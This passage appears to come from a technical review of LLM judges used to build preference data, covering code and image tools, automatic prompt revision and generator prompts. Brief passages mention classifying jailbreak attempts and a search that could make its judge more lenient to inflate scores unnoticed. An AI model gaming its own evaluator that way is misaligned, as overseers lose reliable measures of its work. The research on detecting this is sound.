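Findeis and colleagues found that code execution lowered agreement by up to nine points on easy programming problems. They tested pairs based on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges without tools already scored above 97%. They suggest that the execution pipeline may have added noise.

A tool can lower agreement on easy pairs and raise it greatly on hard ones even if it behaves the same way on both. If it corrects every wrong verdict but reverses one right verdict in ten, a judge that starts at 97% agreement falls to about 90%, because the tool corrects three verdicts in every hundred and reverses about ten. A judge that starts at 38% rises to about 96%.

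Some of the noise comes from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the program runs. A correct program can fail because the sandbox lacks a library it needs or stops it after a few seconds. The easy pairs also cover several programming languages, and the sandbox may not support them all.

A bad test can do the same damage. In the example above, the query doesn't specify what should happen if the list contains only one number. Suppose the judge tests [5] and requires only that the program not crash. The plain program crashes, while the polished one returns minus infinity, which is useless but passes. The test therefore appears to prove that the wrong program is better.

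More tests don't solve this. If a bug shows up on 5% of inputs and the judge expects the wrong output in 2% of its tests, then, assuming independence, ten tests miss the bug 60% of the time and wrongly fail a correct program 18% of the time. Thirty tests miss the bug only 21% of the time, but wrongly fail a correct program 45% of the time. A careful judge could catch the mistake by rereading the query whenever a test fails, but this is difficult in the system of Findeis and colleagues because the final judge receives the interpreter's conclusion without the test behind it.

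### Judging what a program displays

Tests work well for programs with one right output, but many people ask for a web page, a game or a diagram. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people run two models' programs side by side, try them out and vote. The team used about 4,700 of these votes to build BigCodeReward, a benchmark for judges. Each judge compares the two responses twice, once with only the conversation and code, and once with the results of running the code as well, which can include text logs, plots and screenshots.

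The judge can also declare a tie, so guessing evenly among the three options would give about 33%, not 50%. These are some of the accuracies:

| Judge | All tasks, code only | All tasks, with results | Diagrams, code only | Diagrams, with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | 55.0% | 71.8% |
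| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 67.8% |
| InternVL3 78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 39.2% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved overall, by between 1.7 and 9.2 points. Their average gain was 13.7 points for diagrams, 6.8 for problem solving and 5.4 for games. Diagrams gained most, probably because it is hard to picture a diagram from its source code. Zhuo and colleagues write that games also gained a lot and problem solving less, but their figures don't support this.

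The two judges that got worse were both versions of InternVL3. Each lost accuracy on diagrams, games and web pages but gained four or five points on problem solving, where the results are more often plain text. This suggests that they had trouble with the screenshots. A developer should check that a judge can use screenshots before giving it any.

Even the best judge matched the human vote only two times in three. The voters could click buttons and play the games, but the judges had only the initial screenshots, so they couldn't detect, for example, that a game freezes on the first move. The votes also record what people liked, so a judge with a higher score isn't necessarily better at spotting incorrect code.

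### Facts about an image

When the query is about a photograph, there is no program to run, and a judge that looks at the image itself may overlook a detail. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) gives an example of two images generated for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". Only one image showed this arrangement, but a judge based on Qwen3-VL gave both an overall score of 0.848. *AlphaGRPO* recommends asking about single facts instead, such as whether the tree partly hides the bench.

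Image tools can supply such facts. For example, two responses might disagree about whether a photograph of a laboratory bench shows three flasks or four. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label, coordinates and a confidence score, and a program can count the boxes labelled "flask". A segmenter marks the pixels that belong to each object, which helps when flasks overlap. A captioning model describes the scene in a sentence, such as "a woman pours liquid into a flask". Anyprefer's judge for natural images has all three kinds of tool.

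Captions and object detectors can both mislead the judge. A short caption leaves most things out, so an object's absence from it is only weak evidence that the object isn't in the image. A detector counts only the boxes whose confidence scores reach a set threshold. If the four boxes have scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.32, the detector reports four flasks at a threshold of 0.3 and three at 0.5. The lowest-scoring box could contain a vase or a flask half in shadow.

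In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on 118 photographs. They edited each one to remove part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines, and ran two detectors on the original and edited versions.

| Detector | Threshold | Found the part when it was there | Found nothing when it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | Default | 47.4% | 83.8% |
| OWLv2 | Lowered | 80.5% | 41.5% |
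| YOLOE | Default | 8.0% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE | Lowered | 69.5% | 54.2% |

At its default threshold, OWLv2 missed more than half of the parts that were present. Lowering the threshold eliminated most of these misses, but OWLv2 then reported a part in more than half of the photographs where it was absent. In one, it mistook the spout of a drinking fountain for a drain hole. Small parts are harder to detect than whole objects, so a detector should do better on flasks. But if it misses one, a judge that relies on it will prefer the response with the wrong count, and DPO will train the generator towards that count.

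Models can also err by distrusting their tools. *EVA* (2026) reports that vision models with tools fail either by choosing the wrong tool or settings or by ignoring or contradicting the evidence they obtain. Guo and colleagues tested for the second failure by asking ten vision models whether the removed part was visible. The models correctly said no 44% to 75% of the time. When they were first shown a simulated detector result, which always correctly reported that the part was absent, they were right 58% to 73% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 44.1% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 75.4% to 72.0%, a difference of only four photographs.

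Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' expectations override the evidence. They may be right, but some distrust of a detector is reasonable. If a part is equally likely to be present or absent, a result of "nothing found" from OWLv2 at its default threshold raises the probability of absence from 50% to only 61%. The detector in the test was perfect, but a model can't distinguish it from an ordinary one. The test also had the models answer questions, whereas a judge that compares two conflicting responses might examine the disputed point more closely.

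Cropping and zooming avoid false reports because they return part of the image itself, but the judge still has to interpret what it sees. When Guo and colleagues gave three models such tools, accuracy rose by at most about five points. In one case, a model zoomed in on an aeroplane's tail, where the horizontal stabiliser was missing, and concluded that the crop had cut it off.

### Judges trained to use image tools

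*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open vision model, as a judge that calls tools of this sort. The judge can crop and zoom in on images, fetch pages from a long document, and run 19 checks on text, such as counting words or looking for keywords. Like TIR-Judge, it alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it reaches a verdict.

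In one ARM-Thinker example, two responses give different postcodes for the address on a complaint form, 89104 and 89706. ARM-Thinker searched the document, found the address on page 5 and correctly chose the response with 89706. The original Qwen model wrongly identified the address as one in Las Vegas with postcode 89104, and chose the wrong response.

Ding and colleagues trained the judge on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded the judge for trying tools at all. The second mainly rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus if a tool call had succeeded, but the judge still received some reward for a wrong verdict if it had tried a tool. Hu and colleagues found that a similar reward made their search judge search too much, but Ding and colleagues' judge levelled off at about 1.1 calls per question.

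Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. ARMBench-VL is their own, and it mixes questions about fine visual details, long documents and explicit instructions.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench (images) | RewardBench 2 (text) | ARMBench-VL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.1% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 47.8% |
| ARM-Thinker 7B | 67.8% | 59.6% | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

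ARM-Thinker surpasses GPT-4o only on the two benchmarks with images. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on average, although Ding and colleagues write that ARM-Thinker surpasses it.

Most of the improvement remained when ARM-Thinker judged without tools. It scored 59.2% on ARMBench-VL, 13.1 points above the original model, and switching the tools on added another 5.4 points. That last gain may overstate the tools' value, because a judge trained to rely on tools is at a disadvantage without them. A fairer comparison would train a second judge on the same data with no tools, as Xu and colleagues did for TIR-Judge. Tools lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 46.1% to 44.3%, the same pattern that untrained judges showed with a code interpreter.

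The case for looking at the image again is stronger with video. *VR-Thinker* (2025) points out that judges of generated videos usually reason in text alone, without looking at the frames again. Frames also take up so much of the model's input that developers have to leave many out. *VR-Thinker* therefore lets the judge fetch more visual evidence while it reasons.

It is less certain that tools are the best way to make a judge look closely. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to compare five judges that actively gather evidence or check their work. They found uneven gains, though they note that preference-based benchmarks may be a poor measure of the ability to seek evidence. *MJ1* (2026) focuses on training a judge to tie its reasoning to what is visible in the image. It claims the best result so far on Multimodal RewardBench 2 with only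 3 billion active parameters, and reports that structuring the judgement in this way improved accuracy even before any training.

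## Revising the judge's prompt from feedback

Tools give a judge better evidence, but they don't change the criteria in its prompt. If the criterion is to prefer the most complete answer, a judge can confirm every date and still pick the longer response. A developer can rewrite the prompt by hand, or have a language model rewrite it from a record of the judge's mistakes.

### The basic loop

Most automatic methods follow roughly the same steps. They need pairs with trusted labels, divided into a feedback set and a selection set.

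1. Run the judge with its current prompt on pairs from the feedback set.
2. Collect the pairs on which its verdict differs from the label.
3. Show a language model the prompt and these mistakes, and have it write a criticism of the prompt. This criticism is the textual gradient.
4. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to deal with the criticism, usually in several versions.
5. Run the judge with each version on the selection set and keep the version with the highest agreement.
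6. Repeat until agreement stops rising or the budget runs out.

A third set of labelled pairs, which the search never uses, then gives an unbiased estimate of the final prompt's agreement with the labels. Anyprefer's update rule has no equivalent of step 5, so a worse prompt can replace a better one.

### A prompt that rewards length

The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The judge's prompt is "Choose the response that answers the query more completely and in more detail." On the feedback set, the judge makes mistakes like these:

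- Asked when Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize, it prefers a long paragraph that gives 1911 to "In 1903."
- Asked for a one-sentence summary, it prefers a summary of three paragraphs.
- Of two correct explanations of radioactivity, it prefers the one that repeats itself.

The criticism reads: "The prompt treats detail as a merit in itself. It doesn't ask whether the details are correct or whether the user wanted them." A language model then proposes two new prompts:

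- **Version A:** "Choose the shorter response unless it leaves the query unanswered."
- **Version B:** "First check whether each response is correct and follows the query's instructions. Give credit for extra detail only if it is correct and useful to the user."

The selection set has 100 pairs. The longer response is better in half of them and the shorter one in the other half.

| Prompt | Right when the longer response is better | Right when the shorter response is better | Agreement |
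|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 70% |
| Version A | 24 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 71% |
| Version B | 45 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 82% |

Version A addresses the criticism, but it replaces one length bias with the opposite one, and agreement barely changes. Version B narrows the gap between the two kinds of pair from 52 percentage points to 16. Its agreement on 100 new pairs might be only 78%, because luck on the selection set was part of the reason it was selected.

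The judge still makes 18 mistakes with version B. If the judge learned the wrong year for Curie's prize, an instruction to check correctness won't help. The rewriting model could add "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1903" to the prompt, but this would fix only one pair. The selection set guards against such additions as long as its queries differ from those in the feedback set.

### From one criticism to a search over prompts

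ProTeGi, a 2023 method by Pryzant and colleagues, shows a language model four mistakes at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. Each reason leads to one rewrite, and each rewrite to two paraphrases, so four mistakes produce 12 new prompts. The method then draws eight candidates at random for each prompt it started from. A beam search keeps the best four candidates for the next round instead of only the best one, so a prompt that is slightly worse at first can still be kept and improve more later.

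Testing 32 candidates on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi tests them on small samples and decides as it goes which candidate to test next. One version picks the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}},$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the estimate of the prompt's performance so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples it has had, $t$ counts the steps and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. A prompt thus gets more tests if it has done well or if it has had few tests. With a budget of 25 tests per prompt, this rule led to an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.83 at detecting attempts to make a model break its rules, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of tests.

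Pryzant and colleagues tested four yes-or-no classification tasks, not preference pairs. On average, the final prompt did 15.3% better than the one they started from. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because they report the highest test score among the prompts left at the end. Scores peaked after about three rounds and then fell, which they attribute to overfitting or to the search getting stuck. The printed algorithm may contribute to the decline, because it doesn't carry old prompts into the next round and so can lose its best one.

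A criticism can also be wrong. One starting prompt had the judge decide whether a message was an attempt to get around an AI system's protections, and the judge missed a request for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on such attempts. The rewritten prompt had the judge decide whether the message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. Step 5 is meant to catch this kind of rewrite.

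*TextGrad* extends the idea to systems with several steps. A judge with a search tool might write a search query, merge the results and then give a verdict. *TextGrad* records which text led to which, then works backwards. A language model criticises the verdict, uses that criticism to criticise the merged results, and uses both to criticise the search query. If the judge was wrong because its query left out the year, this can trace the mistake to the query. But a mistaken criticism is also passed back to the earlier steps, and *TextGrad* has no built-in check on its criticisms. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds one by splitting the reasoning into steps, writing variants of each and taking a majority vote, which removes only occasional errors, as averaging a judge's repeated scores does. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.4%, with an average of 5.9 model calls.

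A richer version of the loop comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It keeps a growing pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of examples.
2. Give a language model the full record of the run, including the reasoning, tool outputs and scores, along with any written feedback from the evaluation.
3. Have that model work out which instructions caused the failures and rewrite the prompt.
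4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless the score improves.
5. Test the survivors on the whole selection set and add them to the pool.

At the end, the method selects the prompt with the best average score on the selection set. The written feedback can be a compiler's error message or a person's explanation of their rating, and either is far more useful to the rewriting model than a score of 0 alone.

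GEPA also chooses which prompt to rewrite in an unusual way. On labelled pairs, where each verdict is right or wrong, it would set a prompt aside only if another prompt got all the same pairs right and at least one more. It then draws at random from the rest, favouring prompts that are right on more pairs. Suppose one prompt is right on 80 of 100 pairs and another on only 70, including ten coding pairs that the first gets wrong. A search that keeps only the prompts with the highest averages might drop the second, but GEPA can still build on its strength in coding.

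Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average than training the model's weights with reinforcement learning, and used up to 35 times fewer runs. The tasks included mathematics and questions that require several searches, but none involved choosing between two responses, so these gains may not carry over to judges.

### Searching a fixed set of options

*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's prompt as eight settings and uses no written criticism. The settings include the scoring scale, the number of worked examples, whether the judge explains its score, and the order of the prompt's parts. Each has two to six options, which gives 12,960 combinations.

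The search starts from the widely used MT-Bench judging prompt and changes one setting at a time, which takes 20 trials. It then estimates each option's advantage, which is how much better the judge's scores correlate with human scores under that option than under the average option for the same setting. In each of 50 further trials, the search either changes one setting of a good prompt, favouring options that have high advantages or have been tried few times, or tests the untried combination whose advantages have the largest sum.

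Wen and colleagues used half of each human-labelled dataset for the search and the other half for testing. On four tasks in which the judge scores single texts, correlation with human scores rose by an average of 29.4% relative to the MT-Bench prompt. On preference pairs, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the gain was smaller:

| Prompt | AUTO-J | LLMBar | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
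| MT-Bench prompt | 79.2% | 61.9% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Best hand-designed prompt | 80.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| HPSS | 84.7% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 80.5% |

Two thirds of the eight-point average gain comes from LLMBar. The lead over the best hand-designed prompt is about four points, and Wen and colleagues conclude that hand-written prompts for comparing pairs are fairly good. On AUTO-J, the winning prompt differed from the MT-Bench prompt in only one setting.

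Developers can't assume that telling a judge to write its own answer will help, which is a reason to be wary of general advice on judge prompts. Findeis and colleagues raised GPT-4o's agreement on long factual answers with a longer prompt that, among other things, had it write its own answer first. In *HPSS*, having the judge write its own answer along with the rating was the worst of three options for both judges. The tasks differed, though, and the HPSS figures vary widely between datasets.

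### Judges of images

Step 3 of the basic loop is harder when the mistakes involve images, because models reason less well when given many images at once. Captions could replace the images, but an ordinary caption often omits the detail that made the judge's score wrong, such as a hand with six fingers.

In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore revise two prompts, one for the judge and one for the model that describes the images. An inner loop tries several description prompts. For each one, $q$, a language model reads the resulting descriptions and rewrites the judge's prompt from $p$ to $p'$. The description prompt then gets the score

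$$\text{score}(q; p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\bigl[\ell_i(p) - \ell_i(p')\bigr],$$

where $B$ is a batch of images and $\ell_i$ is the judge's loss on image $i$, which is higher the further its verdict is from the human label. A description prompt scores well if it leads to a judge prompt that makes fewer mistakes. The outer loop adopts the judge prompt that the best descriptions produce, and then starts again with new images.

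The experiments used four sets of human-labelled images. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the prompt using up to ten mistakes at a time, for at most five rounds. The table gives F1 scores for two of the three judges. "Best rival" is the best of three other methods: *TextGrad*, Pryzant and colleagues' method with the original images, and OPRO, in which a model proposes new prompts from a list of earlier ones and their scores.

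| Judge | Dataset | No revision | Best rival | Bi-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | UnsafeBench (safety) | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| | SeeTRUE (match with a text) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | ImageReward (preference, 1–5) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| | AGIN (naturalness) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | UnsafeBench | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | SeeTRUE | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | ImageReward | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
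| | AGIN | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Revising the prompt helped in every row, but simpler methods could achieve most of the gain. The second prompt added at most four points. Even after revision, the judges matched people poorly on the two datasets with finer scales.

The score measures whether a new prompt corrects the judge's mistakes, but not whether it causes new ones on images the judge had right, because Pan and colleagues define the batch as a sample of the judge's wrong predictions. Adding some correctly judged images to the batch would easily fix this.

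### When to revise again

A judge prompt that suits current responses may not suit later ones. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call the resulting loss of agreement "judge drift" and point out that it can occur even if the judge itself never changes. Preference data are probably prone to it because each cycle of DPO changes the generator, so a judge prompt tuned to the first cycle's mistakes is later applied to responses with different ones.

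PromptOps is a system that decides when to run the basic loop, which method to use and which feedback to include. Kleinkop and colleagues tested it on conversations from online shops that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge scored 500 turns in sequence, and its error was the average distance between its scores and the human ratings. The baseline used the starting prompt throughout. Revisions took place after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings.

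With GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, three of the methods reduced error by these amounts on one type of stream, relative to the baseline:

| Method | Just before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewriting | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| GEPA, then a choice of worked examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

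In the first method, a stronger model writes twelve new scoring rubrics. The judge's prompt then uses the best rubric from among these and the current one. This method performed best before the change, but afterwards it performed worse than leaving the prompt unrevised. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubric had become too specialised, but they didn't establish this.

The choice of selection set may have slowed the recovery. By default, PromptOps writes new prompts from the latest feedback and selects among them using the feedback from the previous revision. At turn 265, the selection set therefore came from turns 96 to 163, all before the change. A rubric written for the new conversations had to score best on the old ones to be selected. Mixing recent items into the selection set seems like an easy improvement.

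Revising the prompt as soon as errors rose also helped. The rubric method's overall error was 0.47 when the system revised the prompt each time the average error over 20 new ratings reached 0.4, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. GEPA's error was 0.49 with the same trigger and higher on the fixed schedule, though the paper gives that second figure as both 0.55 and 0.59. Reacting faster requires more revisions and quick feedback. In the experiment, an accurate human rating arrived right after every verdict, which Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Each condition also had only a few runs.

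### Revising the program around the judge

Besides its prompt, a judge may include code that selects the evidence the model reads, adjusts the model's score or does part of the scoring itself. *JET*, by Teng, Cai and An (2026), lets a language model rewrite all of this code along with the prompt. The judge had to estimate how well an AI agent had done in WebShop, a simulated online shop that calculates a reward between 0 and 1 for each purchase.

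Teng and colleagues evolved the judge over 20 rounds on 500 records of clothing purchases with known rewards. They used another 300 records to choose which version to keep and 300 more to measure its error. The average error fell from 0.1480 to 0.1168. A judge with a fixed rubric had an error of 0.1576, and a statistical correction of its scores reduced this only to 0.1488.

In one case, the agent had to buy a rug of a certain colour, price and size, and got only the size wrong. The true reward was 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and cited the price as a problem, although it was within the limit. The evolved judge gave 0.83 and identified the size as the only problem.

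Much of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary code. When Teng and colleagues switched off the language model inside the evolved judge, leaving only the code, the error was 0.1153, about the same as before. The language model was still useful for writing explanations.

They then froze the judge and used it to guide the rewriting of shopping agents on other kinds of goods, with the true rewards hidden. If the search could still edit the judge, it might raise the scores by making the judge more lenient, and this would go unnoticed without the true rewards. On new tasks, agents that started from an unimproved program earned an average reward of 0.79 when guided by the evolved judge and 0.70 when guided by the fixed rubric. In a separate comparison, agents guided by the evolved judge earned 0.11 more than agents guided by a judge with only its prompt revised.

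These results come from five runs per condition, and the shop used the same scoring rule for clothing as for everything else. Preference data rarely follow a rule that code can reconstruct this well. The approach looks most promising for queries with explicit constraints or numerical answers.

### Where the feedback comes from

All these methods need a signal that a verdict was wrong, which can be a human label, an outcome that a program can check, or another model's judgment.

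Human labels can correct any preference of the judge that the raters don't share, such as one for long or overly formal responses. But they are expensive, and they pass on the raters' mistakes, as when annotators in Findeis and colleagues' study missed planted errors.

Labels can come from a checkable outcome, such as a unit test, a known numerical answer or WebShop's reward. These labels are easy to produce and consistent, and they help correct a judge that overrates fluent but wrong answers. However, they contain no information about which of two correct poems people would prefer. If all the labelled pairs come from checkable outcomes, the revised prompt may give correctness too much weight in queries where other qualities matter more.

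Another model's opinion costs little and covers any subject, and a strong model can correct a weaker judge where it knows better. Its biases, however, become part of the target. Take again the 1,000 pairs from the discussion of label error, in half of which the longer response is better. The reference model wrongly prefers the longer response in 150 pairs and is right on the other 850. Now compare two prompts for the judge:

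| Prompt | Mistakes | True accuracy | Agreement with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 100, spread at random | 90% | 78% |
| Prompt 2 | 150 from length bias, 100 of them shared with the reference model | 85% | 90% |

The loop keeps prompt 2, even though it is less accurate, because that prompt leads the judge to err in the same way as the reference model. The selection set doesn't reveal this because its labels come from the reference model too. More rounds would bring the judge even closer to the reference model's bias. Kleinkop and colleagues make a similar point about a method that compares prompts without labels: its feedback can only be as good as the model that picks the winners.

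A reference model from another developer helps with some of this, but not with a bias that most models share. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) chose their main judge from a different family than the models that wrote the principles and the responses, so that it would not favour its own family's style.

Letting a model write the criticisms is much less risky than letting it supply the labels. If human labels are used to choose which prompt to keep, a bad criticism mostly wastes a trial, but when the same model also labels the pairs, there is no outside check on its criticisms or its labels.

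### Small sets of labels

Trusted labels are scarce, so a search over prompts can easily overfit them. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true agreement of 75% with the trusted labels, and a developer tests each prompt on 50 pairs. Chance alone moves each result by about six points, so the best of the 20 will appear to reach about 86% on average. With 500 pairs, it would appear to reach about 79%. These figures assume that the prompts' mistakes are independent. Similar prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it still grows as the search tries more prompts.

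The kind of search also matters, because a rewriting model can add a fact or a special case to the prompt to fix a single pair, while the settings in HPSS mostly apply to all pairs. That may be one reason HPSS still did better than hand-designed prompts when Wen and colleagues reduced its labels to about 100 per dataset.

Krishnan and colleagues used as few as 20 preference pairs. A language model reads the pairs and writes principles that explain the preferences. The system merges similar principles, tests them on other pairs and ranks those that pass. To evaluate the principles, the researchers had a judge count how many each response satisfied and pick the response with the higher count.

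| Dataset | Test pairs | Judge alone | Judge with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with bugs | 300 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Code security | 300 | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Therapy responses | 300 | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Stack Exchange answers | 300 | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 44 | 77.3% | 72.7% |

The average rose from 77.3% to 80.6%, but it would have fallen by about one point without the code security dataset, where the judge alone did worse than guessing. A few principles seem to help when one clear idea explains the preferences, such as "prefer the code without the vulnerability". Stack Exchange covers too many kinds of question for one idea to explain its preferences, and counting principles gives a minor one as much weight as a decisive one.

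### Changing the judge model

A revised prompt corrects the biases of one judge, so it may not suit another. An instruction to be suspicious of length could help Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's tests, but worsen Claude Sonnet 4's slight bias towards shorter answers.

The best settings in HPSS also varied by judge. On average, ten worked examples were the best choice for GPT-4o mini and the worst for Qwen 2.5 14B, although the effect differed a lot between tasks. In PromptOps, only two of 23 configurations offered the best accuracy for their cost with both GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4.

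Wen and colleagues describe HPSS as generalising across models, but they ran a new search for each judge. Their results therefore show that the search procedure carries over, but not that a finished prompt does. They did test finished prompts on other datasets, always with Qwen as the judge. In all eight tests, a prompt found on one dataset outperformed the MT-Bench prompt on another, provided that the judge was rating the same quality, such as coherence. Changing the task thus seems less of a problem than one might expect, but the effect of changing the judge remains largely unmeasured. A developer who keeps the labelled pairs can measure it by running the new judge on them with both the old prompt and the revised one.

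## Revising the generator's prompt, alone and together with the judge's

A judge can only choose among the responses it receives. If all five responses to a question about Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize wrongly give the year as 1911, revising the judge's prompt cannot produce a pair whose preferred response is correct. Revising the generator's prompt changes the responses the judge has to choose from.

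### What the generator's prompt can change

A useful pair needs a good preferred response and a dispreferred one that is worse in a way relevant to the query. The generator's prompt affects both. An instruction to check each date might improve the best response. An instruction to name the field of each prize can make the responses vary more in quality, because some will name the wrong field. It can also keep the weaker responses on topic, so that the worst one contains a relevant mistake.

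These effects can work against each other. Suppose each response is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that a batch of five contains at least one correct and one incorrect response is

$$1 - q^5 - (1-q)^5.$$

This is 41% if $q$ is 0.1, 94% if it is 0.5, and 23% if it is 0.95. A prompt that raises accuracy from 10% to 50% therefore more than doubles the number of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but raising accuracy further to 95% removes about three quarters of them.

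Zhou and colleagues tested which end of the ranking matters more to Anyprefer by replacing either the best or the worst of the five responses with the third-ranked one. Pairing the best response with the third gave better results than pairing the third with the worst on all nine of their image benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench, which tests reasoning about pictures, the best and third scored 68.5 and the third and worst scored 66.8, compared with 69.2 for the usual best and worst. Many of the other gaps were tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error, but the consistent direction suggests that a revision should try to improve the best response before it tries to widen the contrast.

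### Comparing prompts by what they produce

Most methods for revising a prompt need questions with known answers. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, replace much of that information with comparisons. Their method starts from a prompt and a written description of good output, and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two prompts from a pool and run the generator with each.
2. Show a language model both outputs and the description, but neither prompt. It picks the better output and writes feedback.
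3. Have a language model use the feedback to rewrite the losing prompt.
4. Add the new prompt to the pool and keep the old ones.

Because step 2 hides the prompts, a line such as "always answer with perfect accuracy" can't influence the choice unless it improves the output.

With GPT-4o as the generator and GPT-5 for steps 2 and 3, 15 rounds brought average accuracy on nine difficult reasoning tasks to 87.5%. Accuracy was 71.3% with a plain prompt, 82.9% with a prompt containing worked examples, 85.0% with *TextGrad* and 87.0% with GEPA. The differences between the best methods are mostly within the variation between runs.

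When the comparing model did not see the correct answers, PrefPO still averaged 83.9%. But the final prompt in these runs seems to have been the one that did best on a separate set of labelled questions, so the result probably still depended partly on labels. On a task about ambiguous sentences, accuracy without labels stayed flat as the number of examples grew from 5 to 50. Singhal and colleagues think this was because the comparing model couldn't tell which outputs were right.

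PrefPO draws its pairs of prompts at random, which wastes comparisons on prompts that have already lost often. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs more carefully by treating the search as a dueling bandit, the problem of finding the best option by comparing two at a time. With 50 prompts there are 1,225 possible pairs, and each needs several comparisons because judges are inconsistent.

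In each duel, the judge compares the answers that two prompts produce for the same question. If prompt $i$ has beaten prompt $j$ in $W_{ij}$ duels and lost $W_{ji}$, the method represents what it knows about the true win rate $\theta_{ij}$ by the distribution

$$\theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,\; W_{ji}+1).$$

The distribution narrows as results come in. After three wins and two losses, a random draw from it falls below one half 34% of the time. After eight wins and two losses, this happens 3% of the time.

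To choose the next duel, the method keeps the prompts that could still be the best. It draws a win rate for each of them against every rival and picks the prompt that beats the most rivals in the draw. It then draws again to pick the opponent that does best against this prompt, excluding those the prompt has already clearly beaten. Close contests therefore get more duels. From time to time, a language model writes variants of the leading prompt, and the method drops the weakest ones. At the end, the method selects the prompt that wins more than half of its duels against the most rivals.

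Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions and judged the answers. Among methods that use no labels, this one did best on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a task that involves tracking seven objects as people swap them, it scored 64.1%, and the next best method scored 54.3%.

It did less well on a task about recognising geometric shapes, and the judge seems to be the reason. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama, the judge, picked the correct one only 59% of the time. The leading prompt stayed at about sixth to eighth out of 20 in true accuracy, regardless of the number of duels. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, that figure of 59% rose to 87%, and the search found better prompts.

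Wu and colleagues also compared duels with a judge that gives each prompt's answers a separate score from 1 to 5. The duels selected the better prompt in seven of eight tests. Anyprefer's pair scorer also gives separate scores. Asking it instead whether the new pair is better than the old one might give a steadier signal for revision, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Feedback from harder questions

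If the generator already answers every available question correctly, there are no failures to use in revising its prompt. *SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write new questions, each meant to be harder than the last. The model chooses the answer first and then writes a question to match, which makes a wrong label less likely.

When the current prompt fails on a question, a language model analyses the error, recommends a change and rewrites the prompt. The new version must first solve the questions that the old one failed, then solve every earlier question again. Any new failure leads to another revision. The next, harder question comes only after the prompt passes both tests. A cap limits the number of rounds. Anyprefer does not recheck earlier cases in this way.

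On six reasoning tasks, SIPDO averaged 87.3% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 85.2% for the best rival method. With GPT-4o, SIPDO averaged 89.1% and the rival 89.2%. When the examples did not get progressively harder, SIPDO's GPT-4o average fell to 73.7%, below the 81.5% of an ordinary prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, so revising a prompt on easy examples can evidently be worse than not revising it.

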